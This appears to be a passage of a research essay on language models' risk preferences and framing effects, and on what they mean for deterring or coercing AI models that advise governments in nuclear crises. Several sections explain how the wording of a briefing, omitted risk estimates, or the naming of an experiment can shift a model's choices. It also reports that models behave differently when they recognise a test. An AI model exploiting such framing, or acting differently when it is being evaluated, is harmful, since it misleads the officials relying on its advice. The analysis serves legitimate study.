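Loss aversion is one of the best-known findings in psychology, and language models are trained on text that describes it. A model that weighs losses twice as heavily as gains might therefore be reproducing a pattern from text about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested how easily descriptions of loss aversion change the choices of two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B.

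In one experiment, the models read about an invented study before being offered the coin tosses. In one version of the study, most people refused to risk $5 to win $6, while in the other, most accepted even when the gain and the loss were equal. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after the first version and about 0.93 after the second. GPT-4o's λ differed less, at about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the number of participants in the invented study from 10,583 to 43 made almost no difference.

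The researchers then gave the models the abstracts of the three real meta-analyses. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after it read Brown and colleagues' abstract and 1.04 after it read Yechiam and Zeif's, compared with 1.09 when it had read neither. Qwen's λ ranged only from 1.05 to 1.17. In the running example, reading Brown and colleagues' abstract would lower GPT-4o's threshold from 8.4% to 5.3%. The full text of the same paper had a smaller effect, giving a λ of 1.52.

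The experiment with real papers has a serious weakness, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. A model that became more cautious after reading about loss aversion may just have been following instructions. The invented studies are better evidence, because the researchers only asked the models to accept or reject each lottery. But their effect shrank in a follow-up in which GPT-4o answered about all the lotteries at once. The human behaviour reported in the studies then changed the model's choices only when the gain and the loss were equal, so copying people did not reduce its expected winnings.

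If models simply repeated the well-known finding that people weigh losses about twice as much as gains, their λ should be about 2 without any prompting. GPT-3.5 fits that description, but most newer models don't. They seem instead to calculate each gamble's expected value and tend to decline when it is zero.

That habit may not amount to a stable preference either. When the models in *The psychophysics of affect* rated how single outcomes would feel, most rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together, the difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano and changed direction for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's λ in choices also rose from 1.07 to 1.28 when all the gambles came in one list instead of in separate prompts. A stable preference shouldn't depend on how the questions are laid out. Fish and colleagues found that lottery scores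 failed to predict advice, which is another reason not to treat a coin-toss λ as a model's attitude in a crisis. An official who pastes a report on loss-averse leaders into a briefing for the model might unintentionally change that attitude.

### Why a bigger catastrophe may not deter more

The thresholds above leave out diminishing sensitivity, which makes a loss of 100 count less than ten times as much as a loss of 10. If the same exponent b applies to gains and losses, the threshold becomes

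1 / (1 + λ · 10^b),

where the 10 is the size of the catastrophe relative to the prize. With the human values b = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, the threshold is 5.5% instead of 4.3%.

*The psychophysics of affect* reports much stronger diminishing sensitivity for some models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the exponents are 0.338 for gains and 0.336 for losses, with a λ of 1.044. With these values, the prize of 10 is worth 2.18 and the catastrophe −4.91, so a loss ten times the size of the prize weighs only about 2.25 times as much. This raises the threshold to about 31%.

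CARA implies the opposite, because each further unit of loss reduces utility more than the last. The difference grows with the size of the threatened catastrophe.

| Size of the catastrophe | Expected value | CARA, a = 0.02 | Gemini 3 Flash's fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 2.8% | 31% |
| 200 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | practically 0 | 17% |

Both the CARA target and the one with the fitted Gemini values would accept less than £5 for certain instead of an even chance of winning £10, so a threatener might not be able to tell them apart by offering a lottery over gains. But doubling the catastrophe from 100 to 200 cuts the CARA target's threshold by a factor of eight and the other target's by only about a sixth. A threatener facing a target with strong diminishing sensitivity does much better by making the catastrophe more likely than by making it worse.

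These values do not establish that Gemini 3 Flash itself needs a 31% risk, because they come from coin tosses over at most £12. In these tosses, the exponent has little effect on which option is better. The fitted values imply that the model accepts a toss once the gain exceeds the loss by roughly an eighth, and a target with linear values and a λ of about 1.13 would do the same. The estimated exponent therefore depends largely on how erratic the choices become as the amounts change.

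The model's other choices also contradict the fitted curve. A target with an exponent of 0.338 would value a 50% chance of £10 at only £1.29 and would turn down most gambles over gains, even good ones. But Gemini 3 Flash took 97% of the gambles that had a higher expected value than the sure option, across all three kinds of gamble. The 31% figure illustrates how strong diminishing sensitivity would affect a threat, but it does not show that this model has it.

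Any such curve may also fail when extended from pounds to millions. Mikaelson and colleagues offered models gambles with an equal chance of paying half or one and a half times an average amount, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. A curve with a fixed exponent predicts the same percentage discount for risk at every scale. Instead, the discount grew from nothing to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to risk-neutral at every scale. All of these gambles were over gains, so they don't show whether the models' sensitivity to losses also changes with scale.

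### Targets that are already losing

Several political scientists have used prospect theory to explain why some targets are hard to coerce. Robert Jervis argued in *Political Implications of Loss Aversion* (1992) that leaders run greater risks to avoid losses than to make gains. In *A Cognitive Theory of Deterrence* (2002), Jeffrey Berejikian applied this to challengers, arguing that those hoping for a gain will be cautious and fairly easy to deter, while those trying to escape a loss will accept more risk. Gary Schaub, in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory* (2004), used the theory to explain why compellence, which often requires the target to accept a loss, is usually harder than deterrence, which requires it to forgo a gain.

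The running example shows how large this effect could be. If a target has λ = 2.25 and otherwise linear values, a 4.3% risk of catastrophe is enough to stop it from seizing a prize of 10. If it already holds the prize and the threatener demands it, compliance means a sure loss of 10, while defiance means either no loss or a loss of 100. Both options now involve only losses, so λ cancels out and the threshold is 10%. Compelling this target therefore takes more than twice as much risk as deterring it. For an expected-value maximiser, the thresholds are 9.1% for deterrence and 10% for compellence.

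A target in decline is even harder to restrain. If restraint means a sure loss of 20 and a challenge could bring the target back to 0, λ cancels again. The threshold is 20% with linear values and about 24% with the human exponent of 0.88. Most of the rise from 9.1% comes from the target having more to win, not from psychology, since an expected-value maximiser would also challenge unless the risk reached 20%.

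The psychological part appears when two targets in this same position see it differently. One still treats 0 as normal. The other has accepted the loss of 20, so it sees a challenge as a chance to gain 20 at the risk of losing a further 80. With the human values for λ and b, the first target's threshold is 24% and the second's is 11.6%. Persuading a target to accept its losses could therefore roughly halve the risk needed to restrain it. But for a model with linear values and a λ of 1.05, the thresholds would be 20% and 19%. If most current models are this close to neutral, the prospect-theory argument hardly applies to them.

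The argument is difficult to test even for human leaders. In *Prospect Theory and International Relations* (1992), Jack Levy warned that a leader's reference point is hard to establish. An analyst who knows that a state took a great risk can always conclude that its leaders felt they were losing. A common example is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941. Japanese leaders faced an oil embargo and expected their position to get worse, which fits prospect theory, but a state that expects to decline may also have good reasons to gamble early that are unrelated to prospect theory. The laboratory evidence comes from individuals who are told the odds, while governments decide in groups and rarely know them. If people's λ is really 1.07, the gap between deterring and compelling them also shrinks to 8.5% against 10%.

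### The reference point of a model acting for a state

A leader may judge gains and losses against what years in office have made seem normal. A model that advises a government has no territory of its own to lose, so its reference point must come from its training or from what the official writes. A briefing might describe an occupied province as lost land to recover or as land the state doesn't hold. A deadline in the briefing could also make restraint a sure loss. In Ge and colleagues' study, conversational models were sensitive to a switch between gains and losses, and reasoning models mostly were not. Payne's *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that the effect depends on the setting and wording.

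A model's earlier results in a task may also affect how it treats risk. Models that had lost money in the contract experiment became less risk-averse, which suggests that they judged new contracts partly against their earlier position, as a declining state might.

Some models also choose differently depending on whom they act for. In one version of their token game, Mikaelson and colleagues varied who would receive the tokens. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 9.48 for another AI and 7.98 for a person. Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer every time. None of the recipients was a government, and the gamble contained no losses. If the extra caution shown when choosing for a person carried over to those conditions, a model acting for a country's citizens might be easier to deter than its choices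 for itself suggest.

Compellence could even be easier against some models than against people. People typically demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, which is one reason to expect them to resist handing over what they hold. Tak and colleagues report that this endowment effect is reversed in models that reason before answering. But an official can tell a model in a briefing that a possession is vital, and the state making the threat will usually not have seen that briefing.

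## How models treat a small chance of catastrophe

The thresholds for loss aversion assume that the target weighs each outcome by its stated probability, but people usually don't. With Tversky and Kahneman's weighting function for losses, the median person treats a 5% chance of loss as about 11% and a 1% chance as about 4%. This hardly matters for a threat of near-certain punishment, since a 95% chance still counts as 85%. But a threat that leaves something to chance relies on risks of a few per cent, where the distortion can double or quadruple the weight of the catastrophe.

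In the running example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% but the target treats it as 11%. The catastrophe then counts for −11, while the chance of winning 10 counts for at most 9.5, so the target holds back even though the challenge is worth 4.5 on average. The threshold is the chance of catastrophe above which the target holds back. Weighting the chance of loss lowers it from 9.1% to 3.9%, and weighting the chance of gain as well lowers it to 3.2%. Adding human loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity lowers it further, to 1.5%. If the target had the same loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity but used the actual probabilities, the threshold would be 5.5%.

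If the same c applies to gains and losses, the threshold is

1 / (1 + 10^(1/c)),

where the first 10 inside the bracket is the size of the catastrophe relative to the prize. A c above 1 shrinks small chances and makes a target harder to deter. At c = 1.5, the threshold is about 18%.

### Estimates for language models

*Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure probability weighting in three models. It used lists of lotteries from a study of people in Vietnam. In the first list, one option paid 20 with a 30% chance and 5 otherwise. The other paid a prize with a 10% chance and 2 otherwise, and the prize rose from 34 to 850 down the list. Each model named the row after which it would switch to the second option, without explaining why, and repeated the whole task 300 times. An expected-value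 maximiser switches once the prize reaches 92. A model that waits longer may dislike risk or may give a 10% chance too little weight. A second list, with chances of 70% and 90%, helps to separate these explanations.

The abstract reports that the models tend to overweight small chances, but only Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro did so on average. GPT-4 Turbo underweighted them on average, though some of its runs overweighted them. When told to imagine a person of a given age, sex and education, GPT-4 Turbo switched to overweighting and Gemini to underweighting.

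Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, put the same 35 choices to seven models, asking each question 256 times. By their criteria, prospect theory described five of the seven models acceptably. The table shows what the fitted weights from both studies imply for the running example, assuming linear values and no loss aversion.

| Whose choices | Weight given to a 5% chance | Deterrence threshold |
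|---|---|---|
| People, Tversky and Kahneman | 11% (losses) | 3.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 14% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.02% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.002% | 35% |

These thresholds range from 1.8% to 35%, but they aren't reliable enough to plan a threat around. The smallest chance in the lists was 10%, so every model's figure for 5% is an extrapolation. The lists also varied the odds only for gains, while every loss had a 50% chance. The thresholds also depend on the other fitted parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash would have a threshold of 13% if the calculation used the estimates of loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity fitted to it.

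The figure for GPT-5 mini is especially doubtful. Its fitted curve treats a 10% chance as if it were 0.14%, which is hard to believe of a model that can do arithmetic. The researchers wanted quick, intuitive answers like those of human subjects, so they told it not to calculate expected values and switched off reasoning in the open models. GPT-5 mini may simply have rejected gambles with a small chance of winning.

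A model's threshold can remain unclear even when its choices are very consistent. Ge and colleagues estimate c = 0.81 for GPT-5.1, which implies a threshold of 5.5%. But their 95% confidence interval for c is 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes that estimate and implies a threshold of 12% to 13%.

Other studies disagree about whether models give small chances too much weight or too little. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) summarises earlier work in which GPT-3 overweighted small chances and GPT-4-era models showed weaker biases. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model tested gave unlikely events even less weight than people did. The task was to choose between red and blue boxes, and a model that always picked the likelier colour might produce a similar estimate without misjudging any odds. *Steering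 Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility nor prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B, a small open model.

Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B showed almost no distortion of probabilities when it could reason first. Their main set of risky choices used chances between 30% and 70%, so this result is also weak evidence about how models treat a 5% chance. Still, it is consistent with Ge and colleagues' lotteries, where reasoning models chose close to expected value. A reasoning model that is free to calculate probably uses roughly the probability it is given. If so, someone making a threat can't count on the model treating a 5% risk as if it were 11%.

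### Stated odds and past outcomes

Ge and colleagues also tested models without stating the odds. They showed the model a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from a lottery, instead of telling it, for example, that the lottery pays 5,000 with an 80% chance. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap.

The table lists the estimates for stated odds first and those for histories second. "Decisiveness" is how reliably a model picks the option to which the fitted curve assigns a higher value. The fit allowed decisiveness to range from 0.01, where the choice is practically a coin toss, to 1,000.

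| | Weighting, c | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 → 0.99 | 1,000 → 460 | 802 → 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 → 1.00 | 832 → 1,000 | 711 → 346 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 → 0.99 | 815 → 147 | 857 → 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.80 → 0.98 | 221 → 4.8 | 244 → 23 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.82 → 0.72 | 181 → 11 | 149 → 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.89 → 0.82 | 27 → 2.6 | 42 → 14 |
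| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 → 0.74 | 205 → 0.01 | 0.01 → 39 |
| People | 0.79 → 0.92 | 96 → 7 | 0.01 → 7 |

The first three are reasoning models, and their choices stayed fairly close to expected value, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's moved noticeably away from it. The four conversational models moved much further away and became more like people. Long context is unlikely to be the cause, because many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20. The smaller open reasoning models also changed sharply when they were given histories, whereas people came closer to expected value.

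The individual values of c are as unreliable here as before, but the drop in decisiveness matters for deterrence. A target that chooses almost at random has no clear threshold of risk at which it holds back, and a larger risk makes it only somewhat more likely to do so.

People show a related gap. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) explains that people tend to underweight rare events when they learn about them from experience, whereas prospect theory, which concerns one-off choices from a description, predicts that they overweight such events. A driver who has never crashed may worry less about crashing than one who has just read the accident statistics.

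Nobody can learn the odds of nuclear war from repeated experience, because a government that goes through one is unlikely to face many more crises. The available record therefore consists of crises that ended without nuclear war. If 20 past crises had each carried a 5% risk of nuclear war, there would still have been a 36% chance that all 20 ended without one. With a 1% risk each, that chance would have been 82%. A model that averaged the outcomes in such a record would estimate the risk at zero.

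Ge and colleagues' histories can't show whether models make this mistake. Their rarest outcome had a 10% chance, so it was missing from only about one in eight histories of 20 draws and from almost no histories of 100 draws. The stability of the best reasoning models suggests they treat a description and a history alike when both contain the same information. A list of survived crises contains less information than an estimate of the risk, and a good adviser should notice what is missing. If a model doesn't notice, an official who fills a briefing with past crises and leaves out any estimate of the risk may make the model much harder to deter.

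### Unknown odds

A threatener who lets a crisis get out of hand usually can't say how likely catastrophe is. Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people may dislike unknown odds for their own sake. Tak and colleagues gave models a version of his urn problem in which one urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, another holds 50 balls in an unspecified mix, and drawing red wins $30. Nothing suggests that the second urn favours either colour, so both urns offer an even chance of winning. Most of the models still picked the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. Olmo3-7B Instruct seemed to be an exception because its choices mostly followed the order of the options.

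This looks like extreme ambiguity aversion, but the test can't measure its strength. A model that picks the known urn only to break ties would choose it every time, and so would a model that would accept a much smaller prize to avoid the unknown urn. Raising the prize on the unknown urn until the model switches would distinguish the two. The test should also reward drawing a black ball in some trials, since a model might be choosing as if the unknown urn has fewer red balls. People differ so much in their attitudes to ambiguity that *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) argues for analysing each person separately.

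If the ambiguity aversion is real, vagueness could strengthen a threat. Suppose the target thinks a challenge carries a 1% to 10% risk of catastrophe. An expected-value maximiser that uses the midpoint, 5.5%, values the challenge at about 4 and goes ahead. A very ambiguity-averse target might assume 10%, value the challenge at −1, and hold back.

But ambiguity aversion can also undermine a threat if the promise not to attack a compliant target is vague. Suppose the threatener might attack even if the target shows restraint, with an unknown probability between 0 and 5%. At worst, restraint is now worth −5, so the target prefers the challenge at −1. A threatener facing an ambiguity-averse target should therefore make it as clear as possible that compliance is safe, while leaving the danger of defiance unclear. Tak and colleagues' urns involved only gains, so it is a guess that models would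 treat unknown chances of disaster this way.

### Odds in words

Briefings often describe a risk as "unlikely" without giving a number. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which compares models with people, pools several studies of how people read such phrases. On average, people take "unlikely" to mean about 20% and "very unlikely" about 12%. Both are above the 9.1% threshold in the running example, so an expected-value maximiser that reads "very unlikely" as 12% would hold back, while one that reads it as 5% would go ahead.

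Wang, Lin and colleagues used bets to infer how models interpret phrases that describe probabilities. A model chose between a stated chance of winning a sum and a chance described only by a phrase, and the researchers looked for the stated chance at which it picked each option half the time. The models ranked 14 phrases in much the same order, and their values were broadly similar to people's, but the exact numbers varied from model to model. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models for a number directly and checks whether the mapping also holds in reverse, from numbers to phrases. The two methods may give different numbers, and what matters for deterrence is the number that guides a model's choices.

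Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the probabilities in their lotteries with phrases, choosing the phrase that each model read as closest to the original number. The fitted loss aversion and probability weighting shifted anyway. For most models c rose, so small chances counted for less than when the prompt gave numbers. Qwen2.5-32B changed less than the small Mistral-7B. Some of the shift could come from imperfect matches, since the researchers had only 14 phrases and had to rescale each pair to add up to 100%. They found no interpretable pattern in the changes. The phrases for the lowest probabilities were "very unlikely" and "highly unlikely", which people read as about 10%, so the study did not test the words an analyst might use for a 1% risk.

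### Rare, ruinous losses

Tests that include a small chance of a ruinous loss are hard to find. Ge and colleagues came closest, with a 10% chance of losing 7. In most other lotteries with an unlikely outcome, that outcome is a large prize, such as the 1% chance of $10 million that Fish and colleagues used.

A model that turns down a small chance of a large prize may be averse to risk in general, in which case a small chance of disaster should deter it easily. Or it may treat very small chances as if they were zero, in which case it would ignore a small chance of disaster too.

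Researchers could easily test this directly by offering a model the choice in the running example and raising p in small steps from 0.1% to 40%. The model can stay at 0 or take a gamble that wins 10 but has a probability p of losing 100. The value of p at which it starts to refuse is its deterrence threshold, so researchers wouldn't need to fit a curve. At 5%, a target with human weights refuses and an expected-value maximiser accepts. At 10%, the expected-value maximiser also refuses, but a target with GPT-4 Turbo's fitted weights still accepts.

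Repeating the test with losses of 200 and 1,000 would show how much a worse catastrophe strengthens the threat. The researchers could then increase the loss until it wiped out everything the model was supposed to protect, and replace the stated odds with a phrase, a range or a record of safe outcomes. The last version should put the same risk into a crisis briefing and ask the model for a recommendation.

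## When the same choice gets a different answer

A deterrence threshold is most useful if it stays the same from one briefing to the next. Suppose a target has Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, and weighs outcomes by their stated probabilities. If its briefing presents the prize of 10 as something to win, the threshold is a 5.5% risk of catastrophe. If the briefing presents the same prize as something the target will lose by holding back, the reference point shifts and the threshold rises to 12.1%. An 8% risk would deter the target after the first briefing but not the second, although only the wording differs.

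A framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same options are described in different words. The best-known example is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when the options were described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant 400 people would die.

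### Crises described as gains or losses

Kenneth Payne tested framing in political and military crises in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*. The five models were GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Each scenario offered half a point for certain, a 50% chance of one point, or a 25% chance of two points. All three options are worth half a point on average, so an expected-value maximiser has no reason to prefer one over another.

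Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version. In the border dispute, the model led State A, and State B's forces had moved into a region that State A claimed. The loss version described the crisis as one in which State A could permanently lose land that was rightfully its own, while the gain version described it as an opportunity to expand State A's control. The model could negotiate (the certain option), match State B's forces (the middle option) or escalate. Each model answered each version 25 times. A further 800 decisions in mathematical notation brought the total to 2,550 decisions.

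| Scenario | Chose a risky option, loss wording | Chose a risky option, gain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Border dispute | 75% | 32% |
| Border dispute, in French | 75% | 60% |
| Maritime crisis | 76% | 45% |
| Trade route | 12% | 18% |
| Sports final | 92% | 11% |
| Business merger | 34% | 38% |
| Career change | 12% | 57% |

In the border dispute, models chose the middle option in 74.8% of answers under loss wording and 32.5% under gain wording. The difference was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wording had little effect on the trade dispute and the merger. In the career scenario the effect reversed, and models took more risk under gain wording.

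Doing the arithmetic does not prevent a model from changing its answer when the wording changes. In two of its answers in the maritime crisis, o3 calculated that the three options were each worth half a point. It matched the other side's forces under loss wording, because negotiating would reward the incursion, but negotiated under gain wording, because that guaranteed progress.

Payne's detailed results contradict the abstract's claim that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. Payne scored the safe, middle and riskiest options 0, 1 and 2, and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average under loss wording. Depending on the model, the difference ranged from 1.40 to 1.84 in the sports final and from 0.24 to 0.64 in the border dispute. Even if the reversed career effect counts as negative, the civilian scenarios average 0.38 and the three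 geopolitical scenarios in English average 0.24. The two military confrontations do stand out for consistency, since all five models took more risk under loss wording in both.

The two versions of the sports final describe situations that a sensible coach would play differently, so it isn't a fair test of framing. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, and a guaranteed half-point lead is very valuable. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and half a point is useless. The border dispute has a milder form of this problem. Recovering one's own land is not quite the same aim as expanding, and part of the 42-point gap may come from that difference. The result is still relevant to a model that advises a government, because real briefings also mix facts and slant.

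The models almost never escalated, doing so in one of 720 valid answers in English. The riskiest play in the sports final had the same stated odds as escalation, yet they chose it 86% of the time when behind. o3's explanations of its choices included casualties, sanctions and damage to alliances, none of which were in the stated payoffs. A model's choice in a crisis can therefore depend heavily on consequences that the briefing doesn't quantify.

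When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choice in mathematical notation, the framing effect vanished. When the models were allowed to call the options equally good, o3 did so in all 200 trials and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose one, both always took the certain option. Payne concludes that the effect comes from the language of the scenarios. But the mathematical prompt defined the value of an outcome as equal to its size and asked for the option with the highest expected value, which amounts to an instruction to be risk-neutral. The experiment therefore shows that the models can follow that instruction, but not what they would have chosen in plain numbers without it.

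These results may also not apply to threats, because Payne only tested choices between options with the same expected value. In the running example, restraint and challenge have the same expected value only when the chance of catastrophe is exactly 9.1%. A model could follow the wording at that point and expected value everywhere else, in which case its threshold would be 9.1% under either wording. The results cannot distinguish such a model from one whose threshold moves by several percentage points.

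### Wording the outcomes and wording the odds

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, ran a cleaner test, because their gain and loss versions stated the same facts. Six models answered four problems modelled on the disease outbreak problem, one about an outbreak and the others about a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. They had to reply with a single letter. All six chose the certain option less often under loss wording, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). GPT-4.1 chose the certain option every time under gain wording but 38% of the time under loss wording.

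In other rounds, the models could first open up to four of seven cards with details such as costs, timing and side effects. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4. But GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick still had gaps of 28 to 66 points with cards, and GPT-4o mini's gap was largest when it read the most cards. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so they may have reduced the gaps by pushing models towards the certain option, without making them less sensitive to wording.

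Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. After opening at most one card, the students chose the certain option 19 percentage points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. This difference isn't comparable with the models' results, because the students always saw the gain scenarios first and the loss scenarios covered different topics.

An official is more likely to ask a model for advice than to ask it to choose between two lettered options. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes in which someone was considering a risky step, such as a treatment or an investment. The prompt gave either the chance of success ("80% chance of success") or the chance of failure ("20% chance of not succeeding"). Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain.

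Changing the wording from gains to losses changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", and only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". When the answer changed, loss wording usually made the advice more cautious. Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" to "no" and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain".

In the disease problem and the border dispute, loss wording instead made models take more risks. The effect depends on which option the wording makes look bad. "400 people will die" presents the safe option as a loss, which makes the gamble more attractive, while "20% chance of not succeeding" draws attention to how the gamble could fail, which makes it less attractive. A crisis briefing can contain both kinds of wording. Describing a province as lost land encourages a challenge, while writing "a 5% chance of nuclear war" instead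 of "a 95% chance of avoiding nuclear war" encourages restraint.

The wording of the odds may matter less at the small risks typical of a threat that leaves something to chance. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study also rated each step's risk from 1 to 5. Loss wording raised the rating by 0.54 points when the chance of failure was 80%, but by only 0.11 when it was 20%. No scenario had a chance of failure below 20% or a failure as catastrophic as a war.

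This kind of framing effect is also easy to reduce. In a follow-up with three models and conversational prompts, the answer changed with the framing in 34% of cases. When the prompt stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, this fell to 6.7%, about as often as answers to identical prompts disagreed. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves only reduced it to 23%. An official can therefore make a model's advice less dependent on phrasing by writing out both numbers.

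### Are reasoning models immune?

Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models were largely insensitive to whether a gamble involved gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive than people. The other studies don't clearly support this difference. Payne found no systematic difference between models that reasoned at length and models that didn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the reasoning models Ge and colleagues found insensitive, but in Zhang and colleagues' main test it changed its advice in 32.6% of cases. GPT-5 did so in 33.4%, and both changed their advice more often than the conversational GPT-4.1 mini.

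Part of the explanation is that the studies tested different things. Ge and colleagues turned the chance of winning a sum into a chance of losing it, rather than rewording a fixed outcome, and counted a model as consistent if it then made the opposite choice. Someone who prefers an 80% chance of winning 5,000 to a sure 3,500 should prefer losing 3,500 for certain to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. A model that calculates expected values passes this test automatically.

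In Ge and colleagues' gambles, one option always had a higher expected value, so a calculation was enough to settle the choice. In Payne's scenarios, the calculation produced a tie. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, it wasn't possible, because the prompts gave probabilities but didn't put a value on every outcome. Reasoning probably protects a model from framing much more when a calculation can settle the choice.

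On this reading, a reasoning model given the running example as a bare gamble would keep a threshold near 9.1% however the prompt described it. A government in a crisis has no agreed figure for what a province or a destroyed city is worth, so a model advising it would have to supply those values, and the wording of the briefing could influence them. None of these framing studies included Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6, so it is unclear how far this applies to more recent models.

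### Models that recognise the experiment

Framing effects appear in most psychology textbooks, so a model might show one because it recognises the test. Chandramouli and Gernand report a result consistent with this. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards, almost all of their remaining framing effect came from the version of the disease problem in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the certain option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. The models may have recognised the famous problem, or the mention of deaths may have affected them, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

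*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested the effect of recognition more directly with gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Some prompts named the psychology experiment, and others presented it as a routine task. Bose also wrote new problems with the same structure as the textbook one, such as problems about fictional logistics failures. Bose measured the framing effect as the share of answers choosing the certain option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording.

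| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook problem | 2 points | 62 points |
| Invented problem | 2 points | 79 points |

The model almost always took the certain option under both wordings when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model behaved much like Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, whose choices differed by 50 points between the two wordings. The effect was larger for the invented problem, so the model wasn't just repeating a memorised answer. It may have learned what people are supposed to do in a framing experiment and applied that to new material.

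Adding a short description of the model's character to the prompt could reverse the result. When the prompt described the model as "skeptical, independent-minded, and comfortable disagreeing with others", the model gambled more under gain wording than under loss wording. The gaps were −32 points for the textbook problem and −46 for the invented one.

Bose tested framing in one model with one problem of each kind, and the prompt named the experiment, so it remains unknown how often models recognise such a test unaided, or whether recognising it would have the same effect. Naming an experiment also doesn't always change a model's answers. In a test of whether models go along with a group's obviously wrong answer, naming the experiment raised gpt-oss-120B's conformity from 0% to 83%, but the conformity of two Llama models stayed close to zero. In one of Payne's mathematical trials, o3 mentioned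 prospect theory and still called the options equally good.

If recognition works this way in military settings, war games could be misleading. A threatener might measure a model's threshold in a game modelled on the Cuban missile crisis, where the model might repeat the decisions recorded in history books. Its choices in an unfamiliar crisis could be quite different. Conversely, a model tested in an unfamiliar game could follow a historical precedent in a real crisis if an official's briefing compares that crisis to a famous one.

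### Repeated runs and paraphrases

Even an identical prompt can get different answers, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should remove nearly all the randomness, but 7% of repeated answers still disagreed.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was an early study of this problem in a military setting. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait, writing their recommendations freely instead of picking from a list. In each of 20 simulations per model, the researchers collected 20 answers to the same prompt and automatically measured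 how similar each pair was in meaning.

A score of 0 meant that two answers were identical, and 1 usually meant that they were unrelated. To calibrate the scale, the researchers altered other texts in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. They treated scores of 0.25 or more as a real difference in meaning. At the default temperature of 1, all five models showed more inconsistency than synonyms or rearrangement could explain, and the four OpenAI models still did at 0.2. For three of those four, rewording the prompt at a temperature of 0 produced about as much variation as a temperature of 0.2.

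These scores measure how much the advice differed, but not whether it differed in riskiness. One pair of answers from GPT-4 scored 0.73, among the highest in the study. One answer recommended talks through the United Nations, withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The other recommended a closed session of the Security Council, a hotline, $200 million to speed up automated defences, and permission to use flares and other non-lethal means. Both plans are fairly cautious, though they have little in common. A model can give very different advice each time and still have a stable threshold, if all the advice avoids the challenge. The models in this study are also old, and Fish and colleagues found that more capable models answer more consistently.

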